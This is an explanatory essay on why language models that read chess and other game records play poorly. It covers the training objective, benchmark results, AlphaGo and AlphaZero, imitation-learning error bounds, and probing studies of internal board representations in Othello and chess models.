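# Why reading about games does not teach language models to play them well

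## What a language model reads about games, and what playing well requires

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers train such models on enormous collections of writing, much of it from the web. This writing includes a great deal about games, such as centuries of chess game records, rule books, opening manuals, match commentary and step-by-step guides to video games. Despite this training, most language models did not play well for several years. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, tested more than 50 of them and found that most could not consistently beat an opponent that picked its moves at random.

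Most of the evidence on this subject comes from chess, partly because so much has been written about the game and partly because chess engines (programs that play chess, such as Stockfish) can grade every move.

### Predicting the next piece of text

The first stage of training is called pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the quantity that training makes smaller, called the loss, is

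$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually followed.

This formula doesn't measure whether a move helps to win. When the text is a chess game, the next token is a move (or part of one) that someone played, and the formula treats blunders and brilliant moves the same way. Suppose that in a certain position 70% of recorded players make a natural capture that loses a piece, while 30% find the right move. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to the two moves has an average loss of about 0.61. A model that assigns 0.99 to the right move and 0.01 to the blunder has an average loss of about 3.23, so training pushes it back towards the blunder. *ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) points out that next-token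 training on game records includes imitation learning, which means training a policy (a rule for choosing moves) to copy recorded moves. The question of how well a player can learn to play by copying predates language models.

A pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Feng and colleagues, for instance, trained an open model on chess material to produce a base version, then on questions, answers and conversations to produce a chat version. Reasoning models go through a further kind of post-training, usually with rewards for correct answers, and then write out a long chain of thought before they reply. The chatbots people try to play chess with have been post-trained in some way, so their games are poor evidence about pretraining alone.

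### Kinds of game text

Here is a short move record in PGN, the standard format for chess games:

```
[WhiteElo "1510"]
[BlackElo "1475"]
[Result "0-1"]

1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 ...
```

The bracketed lines give the players' ratings and the result, a win for Black. The moves follow in order, starting with a white pawn to e4, a black pawn to c5 and a white knight to f3. A reader has to replay the game from the start to find out where the pieces stand. "Nf3" leaves out the square the knight came from, because anyone with a board can see which knight can get there. The record also omits the reasons for the moves and the alternatives the players rejected, and it doesn't mark the move that lost White the game.

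The same position looks like this in FEN, a notation for single positions:

```
rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2
```

The line describes the board row by row, starting from Black's side, with capital letters for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The "b" that follows means that Black moves next, and the remaining fields cover castling, a special pawn capture and two move counters. FEN records almost all of the state, which is the full situation at one moment, but it doesn't include the game's history or indicate who is better or what to play.

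Commentary fills some of that gap by explaining the purpose of a move. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an annotator explains Black's reply in this opening by writing, "Black aims to control the center and create imbalances early on." But the remark fits many games and would not help anyone choose a move ten turns later. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (2019) uses a collection of 298,000 moves paired with comments from an online forum, which its compilers sorted into description, quality, comparison, planning, context and general remarks. The general remarks are usually about the players or the tournament, so they don't help a reader play better.

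A walkthrough is a guide to playing through a video game. A typical line might read, "Take the left door, grab the brass key, and save before the boss, who is weak to fire." This is direct advice, which move records never offer. However, the writer assumes the reader is looking at the screen. A player who entered the room from the other side, or who has already used the key, needs to work out the situation first, and the guide doesn't help with that.

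Game records without commentary far outnumber those with it. The public archives of Lichess, a free chess site, hold about 5.2 billion games from 2013 to 2023, according to *UniMaia* (2026). Feng and colleagues searched for every sort of chess text and gathered roughly 21 million complete games (17.5 million from Lichess, 3 million between engines and 440,000 by professionals). They found only 245,000 annotated games, about one for every 85 without annotations, along with about 8,000 books, 73,000 blog articles and 140,000 forum posts.

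Makers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't say how much of this a given model has read. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) argue in *ChessQA* that models have almost certainly met the standard chess notations, which are all over online databases and forums. That seems a safe inference about the formats, but we still don't know whether a model trained on a few thousand games or a few billion, or whether anyone filtered out the weak ones.

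### What a player has to do

A beginner's trap in chess shows how many separate things go into one decent move. The game opens 1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4. White's queen and bishop both attack the pawn on f7, next to Black's king, and White threatens to take it with the queen, which would be checkmate.

To survive, Black must know the rules, including how queens and bishops move and what checkmate is. Black must also track the state, which here means knowing, after reading five or six symbols, that the queen is on h5 and the bishop is on c4. Valuing options means judging how good each resulting position would be, with being checkmated the worst. Search means trying moves and replies before choosing. The natural developing move 3...Nf6 looks excellent because it attacks the queen, but it allows 4. Qxf7, which is checkmate. Black then has to act on the result of the search by playing a move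 such as 3...g6, which blocks the queen's path. White can retreat the queen to f3 and renew the same threat, so Black has to notice it again, and has to recover from whatever goes wrong later.

Wen and colleagues built a similar benchmark. Its 3,500 questions cover rules and board states, recurring patterns, short calculations, evaluating positions, and choosing the best written comment. Some of the state-tracking questions give a starting position and up to 15 moves by one side or the other, and ask for the exact position that results. Because the questions test each ability separately, they can show which one fails, but not whether a model combines them over a whole game.

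A model that almost always chooses a legal move in single positions can still make an illegal move in most of its games, because a long game gives it many chances to err. If 99% of its moves are legal and its errors are independent of one another, the chance of getting through 40 moves without an illegal one is $0.99^{40}$, or about 67%. At 97% per move, the chance is about 30%.

### Measuring skill

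Win rate is the obvious measure, and it is easy to misread. Kolasani and colleagues compute a score as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{games}}\right) + \frac{1}{2}$$

which amounts to counting a draw as half a win. By this formula GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, scored about 48% against the random mover, apparently an even contest. In fact it won 3.3% of its games, lost 6.7% and drew the other 90%. Its games lasted 195 half-moves on average (a half-move is one player's turn), when the test cut every game off at 200. GPT-4o could keep a game going but could hardly ever finish one.

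The random mover is a useful baseline because its only skill is following the rules. In the same tests, each model played 30 games against it and could ask at any time for the current board and a list of legal moves, so tracking the state should have been a small problem. The 29 models without special reasoning training still won an average of 0.7% of their games, and 71.9% of their games ended because the model failed to give a valid instruction. The 15 reasoning models won an average of 45.4%, and 24.4% of their games ended because of such a failure.

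Legal-move rate is the share of a model's attempted moves that the rules allow. A low rate can reflect illegal moves or replies that the software can't read. In *ChessArena* (2025), which pits language models against each other and against simple opponents, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 produced a legal move only 47.3% of the time when the prompt didn't list the legal moves. But 51.1% of its replies were in an unreadable format, and just 1.6% were illegal chess moves. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on chess made legal moves 99.6% of the time with the list and 69.3% without it. Forfeits also distort win rates. The player that moved at random won 91 games, 87 by forfeit and 4 by checkmate. In the later published version, *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 language models beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like a human amateur, though newer models have since surpassed that result.

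For models that stop early, the share of a game they complete may be a better guide. In an example from the notes to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard, a model that averages 100 of the 200 allowed moves completes 50%.

The Elo rating is the usual measure for players who can finish their games. If a player has rating $R$ and the opponent has rating $R_i$, the player's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_i - R)/400}}$$

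With a lead of 200 points, the exponent is $-0.5$ and $E = 1/(1 + 0.316)$, or about 0.76. A lead of 400 points gives $1/(1 + 0.1)$, or about 0.91. Because a draw counts as half a win, 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

To rate a language model, Kolasani and colleagues had it play an engine at several fixed strengths, then solved for the rating at which its expected total score equals the points it actually won. This gave o3, at its low reasoning setting, a rating of about 758. The precision of a rating depends on the number of games. By their formula for the standard error, 30 games against an evenly matched opponent give a 95% interval of roughly ±124 rating points, so a small gap between two models is weak evidence that one plays better.

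Ratings from different pools of players can't be compared directly. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone in a pool would leave every prediction the same. The figure of 758 is based on an engine whose makers matched its levels to Chess.com ratings. A rating of 758 on Lichess or from the international chess federation, FIDE, would indicate a different strength.

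Results also depend on the harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its low setting, scored 73% against an opponent that moved at random when it had to request the board and the legal moves, and 97% when the prompt supplied both. Each condition had only thirty games, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of what looks like bad chess is difficulty using the harness.

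### The puzzle

The first question is how much playing skill a model gets from text alone, meaning pretraining on what people have written about games, with no reward for winning, no engine to grade the moves and no practice. The second is which of the abilities above such a model lacks, and what developers had to add to supply them. The best models of late 2026 play far better than those of 2023, reaching a strong club level at chess when they reason before moving, so a good answer has to explain the improvement as well as the earlier failures.

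Secrecy about training data makes both questions harder to answer. A commercial model that plays well may have read more games, or practised, or learned to calculate in writing, and we cannot tell which from its moves alone. One way around this is to vary how familiar the positions are likely to be. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) did this in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, using three sets of 500 positions. The first set came from well-known openings, and each position appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The second came from playing 20 random half-moves from the start, and the third from placing pieces on the board at random. They graded each move by how much it worsened the player's position in Stockfish's evaluation, and gave illegal moves the maximum penalty.

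Play got worse from each set to the next. On the scattered boards, models that did little or no written reasoning chose moves about as bad as random legal ones. Illegal moves also became much more common there, and this is more telling than the poor play because the rules are the same on every board. The test can only estimate what the models had read. A human player would also find the scattered positions strange, but would probably still remember how the pieces move.

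## Learning from human games before language models (2010 to 2019)

Researchers had learned a good deal about copying recorded moves before large language models existed. The best-known case is Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn from databases of games and, later, from self-play.

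### Copying strong Go players

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. One part of it was a network that copied people. The researchers took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on an internet server and trained the network to give a high probability to the move the human had chosen. On a million positions that they kept back for testing, its favourite move matched the human's 57.0% of the time. The best earlier system had managed 44.4%. (A slightly less accurate but much faster version went into the match program.)

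This network had an easier task than a language model reading a move record, because it did not have to work out the board position from a list of moves or learn the rules from examples. Its input was a stack of 48 grids that showed where every stone stood, along with facts such as how many stones a move would capture. Its output covered only legal moves.

The copying network earned an Elo rating of 1517 when it chose moves directly from its own probabilities, without search. Pachi, a free program that ran hundreds of thousands of simulations before each move, was rated 1298, and the commercial program Crazy Stone was rated 1929. Copying alone had made the network a decent amateur, but Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 2908 on the same scale.

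The other parts of AlphaGo closed that gap:

| Parts in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Copying network alone | 1517 |
| Copying network and search, with a value network | 2177 |
| Copying network and search, with playouts | 2416 |
| Copying network and search, with both | 2890 |

A playout is a quick simulated game from some position to the end, with a very simple move predictor choosing moves for both sides. This predictor had also learned from human games, so the version rated 2416 used no self-play. Search had added about 900 points to what the program learned from human records. A value network, which estimates who will win from a position and was trained on self-play, added another 474. With more hardware the full program reached 3140, and it beat Fan Hui by five games to none in October 2015.

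AlphaGo's search ran many simulated lines of play from the current position. At each step of a line it chose the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average result of the lines that have gone through that move so far, $P$ is the probability from the copying network, and $N$ counts the visits. Suppose the network gives one move 0.30 and another 0.05, and both look equally good. The search starts with the first move, but after six visits that move's bonus has fallen to 0.30/7, or about 0.04, and the search turns to the other one. Human habit decides where the search looks first, and the results of looking gradually take over. At the end AlphaGo played the move with the most visits.

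Self-play training changed what the network learned from a game. When a network copies, each update makes the recorded move more likely, however the game ended. For self-play the researchers multiplied the same update by the result:

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

Here $\rho$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and $z_t$ is +1 if the player who made move $a_t$ went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The update makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The researchers started from the copying network and trained it this way for a day against earlier versions of itself. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the copying network, with neither side using search.

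The weaker network, which copied human moves, worked better inside the search than the network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training settles on a single best one. Human game records therefore seem to be a good source of candidate moves.

The human games were much less useful for learning to judge who is winning. When the researchers trained a value network on the results of these games, it memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on training games and 0.37 on new ones. The average game supplied about 184 examples of a move but only one result, which all of its nearly identical positions shared. When the researchers switched to 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, the error on new positions fell to 0.234.

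### Programs that used no human games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, then dropped the human games altogether. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random numbers in its network and played against itself, searching before every move. Each position gave the network two things to learn: the probabilities $\pi$ that the search assigned to the moves, and the result $z$ of the game. With $p$ for the network's own move probabilities and $v$ for its estimate of the result, training reduced

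$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. The second part has the same form as the next-token loss, so AlphaGo Zero was also a copier of sorts. But it copied moves that a search had just examined, and these were usually much stronger than the moves the network would have picked unaided. A better network then made the next search better.

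After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. A more informative test compared two networks of the same design, one trained on human games and the other through self-play. The network trained on human games predicted professional moves more accurately, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of self-play training. Among networks that copied human moves, better prediction had gone along with better play, but this did not hold once a player learned from something other than people.

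After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching. The 3,055 rating is close to that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, which did search. It is only roughly comparable with the original copier's 1,517, because the AlphaGo Zero network was also bigger and of a newer design. Still, a network can evidently play very well without searching during the game if it has learned from good enough moves.

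In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and called the program AlphaZero. It received the rules but no human games. In chess it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games in that time. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish had one gigabyte of memory for storing its analysis and a fixed minute per move, which may have favoured AlphaZero somewhat. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

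During training, AlphaZero also came to play each of the 12 openings that people play most often. Many chess books cover these openings, but AlphaZero found them without the books, using only the rules, a search and enough practice. This raises the question of what a program with only the books would lack.

### How a copier's errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, identified a problem with training a system to copy a teacher. Most machine learning assumes that the examples a system meets in use will resemble those in its training, but a player's moves affect which positions it meets next. Once the system makes a move its teacher would not have made, it may reach a position that its teacher never faced and that its training did not prepare it for.

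Their result puts a number on the damage. Take a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and write $J(\pi)$ for the total expected cost of following policy $\pi$. Let $\pi^*$ be the teacher's policy. Suppose that in the states the teacher visits, the copier disagrees with the teacher at an average rate of $\varepsilon$ per step. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

Adding the chances of a disagreement over all $T$ steps gives $\varepsilon T$, so the chance that at least one occurs is at most $\varepsilon T$. If none occurs, the copier does exactly what the teacher would have done and incurs no extra cost. If one does occur, we can't assume anything about what follows, so we use the worst possible cost, which is 1 on every step, or $T$ in total. Multiplying $\varepsilon T$ by $T$ gives the bound.

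With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 40$, one might expect $0.01 \times 40 = 0.4$ mistakes in a run. The bound allows a cost of $0.01 \times 40^2 = 16$. For a case that reaches 16, imagine a copier that goes wrong on the first step 40% of the time and would never go wrong later on the teacher's path. Its average error rate is still 1%, but each wrong start ruins all 40 steps, and $0.4 \times 40 = 16$. If instead the risk is an even 1% on every step, and each step from the first error onwards costs 1, the expected cost is

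$$40 - \sum_{t=1}^{40} 0.99^t \approx 7.2$$

which is less than half the bound but 18 times the naive figure.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the example of a sequence predictor that always sees the correct previous item during training but afterwards has to build on its own previous output. Language models are pretrained in the same way. By their formula, an error rate of 1% in training leads to about 6.4 mistakes on average over 40 items.

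These are worst cases. In chess the harm is often smaller, because a player who departs from the teacher's path with a different but sound move has lost nothing. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that the quadratic growth can be avoided. It studied copiers that train with the logarithmic loss, as language models do, and use the same policy at every step. If the teacher always makes the same choice in the same state, and some setting of the copier's parameters would reproduce the teacher exactly, then for a given number of demonstrations the copier's shortfall in payoff grows only in proportion to $T$. If the total payoff has a fixed range, as in a game that ends in a win or a loss, the shortfall need not grow with $T$ at all.

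For games, the doubtful condition is that the learner can reproduce its teacher. A master's move may rest on ten minutes of calculation that the record leaves out, and a network that answers at once may have no way to match it. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025), which studies learners that can't fully match their teacher, again describes quadratically compounding errors for those that only copy. All these results measure how far a copier falls short of its teacher, and in most game records the teacher is an amateur.

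### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts with ordinary copying. The learner then plays by itself, and the program records the states it reaches, including the bad ones. An expert marks what they would have done in each state. The program adds these answers to the training data, retrains the learner on all of it, and repeats the process.

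The researchers tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A human drove, and the learner copied the steering. With plain copying, extra laps of human driving didn't reduce the falls, because the laps were much alike and a good driver rarely shows how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the plain copier kept getting stuck against obstacles because its teacher, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them and never showed how to get free. A modern network would probably copy better than these very simple learners, but it still couldn't learn an escape that isn't in its data.

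For DAgger the extra cost is roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 1$ and the numbers used above, that comes to 0.4 plus a constant. The benefit depends on being able to recover from mistakes, and an expert who takes over one move after a chess player overlooks a checkmate is too late to help.

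A fixed body of text can't respond to a learner's mistakes, because it was written before the learner made them. A larger collection helps somewhat, since a model that reads billions of amateur games will see many bad positions and how play continued. But those continuations are amateurs' moves, and no one can ask a master what to play in the particular bad position the model has just reached. AlphaGo Zero had something close to that help, because its search supplied a better move to copy in each position, good or bad, that it reached through its own play. Developers eventually let language models practice too, through reinforcement learning.

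### Reading the manual while playing

Unlike move records, which show what people did, manuals give advice. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014; work first published in 2011) tested whether a program could use such advice to play Civilization II, a game in which players found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. A typical turn offered around $10^{21}$ combinations of actions. The official manual had 2,083 sentences, including tips such as building a city on grassland with a river running through it.

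Before each turn, the program played 500 simulated continuations of 20 steps each and compared its score with the opponent's. For every action it considered, a small neural network picked the sentence of the manual that seemed most relevant and labelled its words as describing an action, a situation or neither. The network then combined those words with features of the game to estimate how good the action was. It was given no explanation of what the sentences meant. If irrigating land led to higher scores in the simulations, the network strengthened the link between that action and the word "irrigate". It relearned these links from scratch on every turn.

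The researchers ran 200 games of 100 steps with each version against the game's built-in opponent and counted any unfinished game as not won:

| Version | Games won within 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0% |
| Search with a similar network, no text | 26.1% |
| Same program, manual with its words scrambled | 40.3% |
| Full program with the manual | 53.7% |

The program won 65.4% of full-length games with the manual, and the best version without text won 31.5%. The papers from 2011 reported higher win rates for all versions because the game software crashed more often in games the program was losing. The scrambled manual is a fairer comparison than no text. About half of the improvement in the shorter games remained when the text was scrambled, presumably because the larger network could fit the game better. Reading accounts for the rest, about 13 percentage points.

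The manual helped mostly at the start. When the researchers took it away after 50 steps, the program still won 53.3% of its games. Branavan and colleagues point out that the manual is for first-time players and offers little help with later stages. The manual alone also could not have taught the program to play, because every link between words and actions began at zero. Without simulations, the program would have had no basis for choosing one action over another. The manual made an existing search more efficient by steering it sooner towards promising actions.

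### The view from 2019

Someone who knew this work in 2019 could have made fairly specific predictions about a model that learns only by reading. It would play openings well, because so many records contain them. It would then make natural-looking moves for a while, perhaps at the level of a decent amateur, as the AlphaGo network trained to copy human moves did. Its play would get worse in positions that people seldom reach, including those its own mistakes led to. It would be poor at telling who was winning. More games by the same kinds of players would bring it closer to their level but not far beyond it, and strategy guides would add little unless something tied their words to the position on the board.

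AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the Civilization program all received the current state of the game directly from the game software. A model that reads move records has to track the state itself, and none of these experiments tested whether predicting text would teach it to do so.

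## Whether a model that reads moves knows where the pieces are (2020 onwards)

People rarely notice state tracking as a separate skill, because the board in front of them does the remembering. Consider a common chess opening: 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 4. Bxc6 dxc6 5. O-O. From the third move on, a reader without a board has to make these changes:

| Move | What changes |
|---|---|
| 3. Bb5 | A white bishop leaves f1 (which the record doesn't mention) and lands on b5 |
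| 3...a6 | A black pawn goes from a7 to a6 and attacks the bishop |
| 4. Bxc6 | The bishop goes to c6, and the black knight that arrived there on move 2 leaves the board |
| 4...dxc6 | The pawn from d7 takes the bishop, which opens the file in front of Black's queen |
| 5. O-O | White's king goes from e1 to g1 and a rook from h1 to f1, and White can't castle again |

Black's queen can now go from d8 to d4, although it hasn't moved and doesn't appear in the record. Until Black's fourth move, the pawn on d7 blocked it. Chess has no hidden information, whereas a poker player also has to keep track of what the opponents might hold.

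A move record doesn't show the board because the moves already determine it, and people who replay a game have a set or a screen. Pretraining on move records therefore never shows a model the correct board. A model could predict the next move well by tracking the pieces, or it could learn which moves tend to follow which others.

### Testing a model through its moves

In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) further trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 2.8 million chess games. The model learned recognisable openings. One game they print begins with the Najdorf Sicilian, a famous defence, but later includes the illegal move "axa4", in which a pawn captures straight ahead instead of diagonally. About 10% of the model's moves in live play were illegal, and a chess program had to filter them out. The researchers charted how much weight the model gave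 to different parts of the record, but they didn't test whether it represented the board internally. They wondered whether a simple statistical chain of moves might look just as convincing to a casual observer.

A year later, in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) found a way to test whether a model knows where the pieces are using only the notation. They trained a network of GPT-2's design from scratch on games in which each move is written as its starting and ending squares, so the bishop move above becomes "f1b5". Then they gave it the beginning of a new game followed by a starting square, such as "f1", and checked which square it predicted next. In one of their examples, the piece on f1 is a bishop that can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the network had lost track of which piece was on f1,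 and a prediction of g2 would suggest that it had missed the pawn there.

The test positions came from 51 to 100 half-moves into a game, well past any memorised opening. The share of legal predictions depended heavily on the number of training games:

| Training games | Legal square for the piece that moved next | Legal square for some other piece |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% |
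| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% |

Performance fell when the researchers let the network see only the last 50 squares of the record. With 50,000 training games, for example, it dropped from 92.9% to 86.0%. A rook may stay on one square for thirty moves, so the network needs the whole game to track it.

In another version, the researchers added piece letters to some of the training moves, so that they could enter "N" and see where the network located a knight. After training on 200,000 games, it named a correct square 100.0% of the time for the kind of piece that moved next and 99.6% of the time for other kinds, but it chose a legal destination only 97.0% and 93.1% of the time in the same two cases. Finding a piece is easier than working out where it can go, which also depends on what stands in its path and whether the move would expose the king. The model therefore probably makes some illegal moves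 because it misapplies the rules, even though it tracks the position mostly correctly.

### Looking inside the network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) switched to Othello, where players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc flips every straight line of opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of its own colour. The game record lists only the squares where players placed discs, so one move can flip several discs that the record doesn't list.

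The researchers trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it. A network trained on the rest still had an error rate of 0.02%.

To look for a board inside the network, they used probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train separately. It takes the network's activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) and predicts what is on a given square. The simplest kind is a linear probe,

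$$p = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $W$ holds the probe's own adjustable numbers, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities for black, white and empty. If the probe works on new games, the activations contain the information. But a powerful probe might compute the board by itself, so researchers prefer weak ones and compare the results with those from an untrained network.

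Li and colleagues' linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, only a little better than on an untrained network. A two-layer probe got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

Even a perfect probe can't show that the network uses the information, so the researchers also intervened. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, then let the network finish its computation. If the network relied on this internal board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting legal moves missed and illegal moves included, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, which is hard to explain if the network has only memorized sequences.

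Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong thing. Othello-GPT doesn't sort discs into black and white. It sorts them into those of the player about to move and those of the opponent, so the label of an unchanged disc switches every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, while those for black, white and empty stayed at about 75%. This also made interventions simpler, because the researchers could change a disc by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations:

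$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the direction for, say, "mine", and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. These pushes left an average of 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one. However, late in the game, the network often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board, so it seems to have some shortcut as well.

Othello-GPT learned from random games, and Nanda and colleagues' techniques worked poorly on a version trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the collection of human games was too small. Karvonen trained a 16-layer network to predict the next character in 16 million chess games from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello collection. The network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of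 its games, each differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. On a 64-square board, 99.6% accuracy means about one wrong square in every four positions, though some of the errors may come from the probes rather than the network. Karvonen then picked a piece that the network was about to move and erased it from the network's internal board, leaving the written record of moves unchanged. Without the erasure, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece, mostly because it tried to move the missing piece. The erasure raised the share to 92.0%.

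Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven established language models on Othello in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, and all seven also developed an internal representation of the board. These experiments show that predicting moves can teach a network to keep track of a board, but not what happens in a commercial chatbot, whose training data mixes chess games with other text.

### Doubts about these internal boards

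Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a variant of Connect 4 in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to show that a model can make legal moves without tracking the board. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column with space is legal. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a model that gives each column a probability of 1/7 on every turn makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

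They propose a stricter test. If two move orders $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to the same board, a model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both:

$$L(s_1) = L(s_2)$$

Here $L(s)$ is the set of continuations in which the model gives every move a probability above 1%. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one order and checked them after the other, and a single mismatch failed the pair. They also tested whether a model could tell different boards apart, by checking if it accepted continuations that were legal on only one of them. Finally, they replaced some of the model's moves with other legal moves picked at random, and counted the games it still completed legally. They ran all this on the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on human championship games:

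| Test | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same continuations | 0% | 98% |
| Continuations that separate two boards, correctly accepted | 27% | 100% |
| Legal games with no replaced moves | 100% | 100% |
| Legal games with 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

The first test is harsh on a model of human play. It counts a legal move as forbidden if the model gives it a very low probability, but the order in which people reach a position can reveal something about them, so a good predictor may rightly give different probabilities to the moves that follow. This doesn't explain the results with replaced moves, where the championship network produced illegal moves in almost every game. The championship collection had only about 140,000 games, though, so it's unclear whether the network failed because people played them or because there were so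 few, and Vafa and colleagues didn't test a network like Karvonen's.

They also gave general language models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated the two sets consistently only 21% of the time.

Another doubt concerns how Othello-GPT computes its board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report by a group working under Nanda, found evidence of many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 aren't empty, then B4, C4 and D4 are marked as the opponent's. This is often right, and later layers correct it when it is wrong. The group also found 610 neurons that each detect, almost perfectly, patterns that make a move to one particular square legal.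 They thought the network probably didn't have a compact general method as well, but couldn't rule one out.

A collection of rules can still work out the state of the board, and the interventions show that the network uses the result. But such rules may fail in unusual positions, which could explain why Othello-GPT still occasionally makes illegal moves that a short program would avoid.

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues from chatbots' illegal moves that language models never form a stable, updatable representation of the board. He says they get through the opening because it is full of familiar sequences, then go wrong in the middlegame. ChatGPT correctly explained to Marcus that a queen can't jump over a knight, but made that move in a reader's game. OpenAI's o3 tried to capture with a pawn that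 was shielding its king from the enemy queen. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher, whom Marcus quotes, got o3 to play an illegal move after four moves in one game and six in another.

*Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* reports that its author, a strong amateur, had a similar experience with o4-mini. The model played almost perfectly for 15 moves and had the better position, then hallucinated.

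Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found such a model in any game more complicated than Othello. Karvonen's chess network, published more than a year earlier, is a counterexample. The pawn capture is also weak evidence of a missing internal board, since human beginners who can see every piece overlook pins too. Marcus's point about reliability is stronger, because an internal board that is right in most positions is less dependable than the record an ordinary chess program keeps. Karvonen's small network was also trained only on chess, so it provides little evidence of what ChatGPT had learned by 2025.

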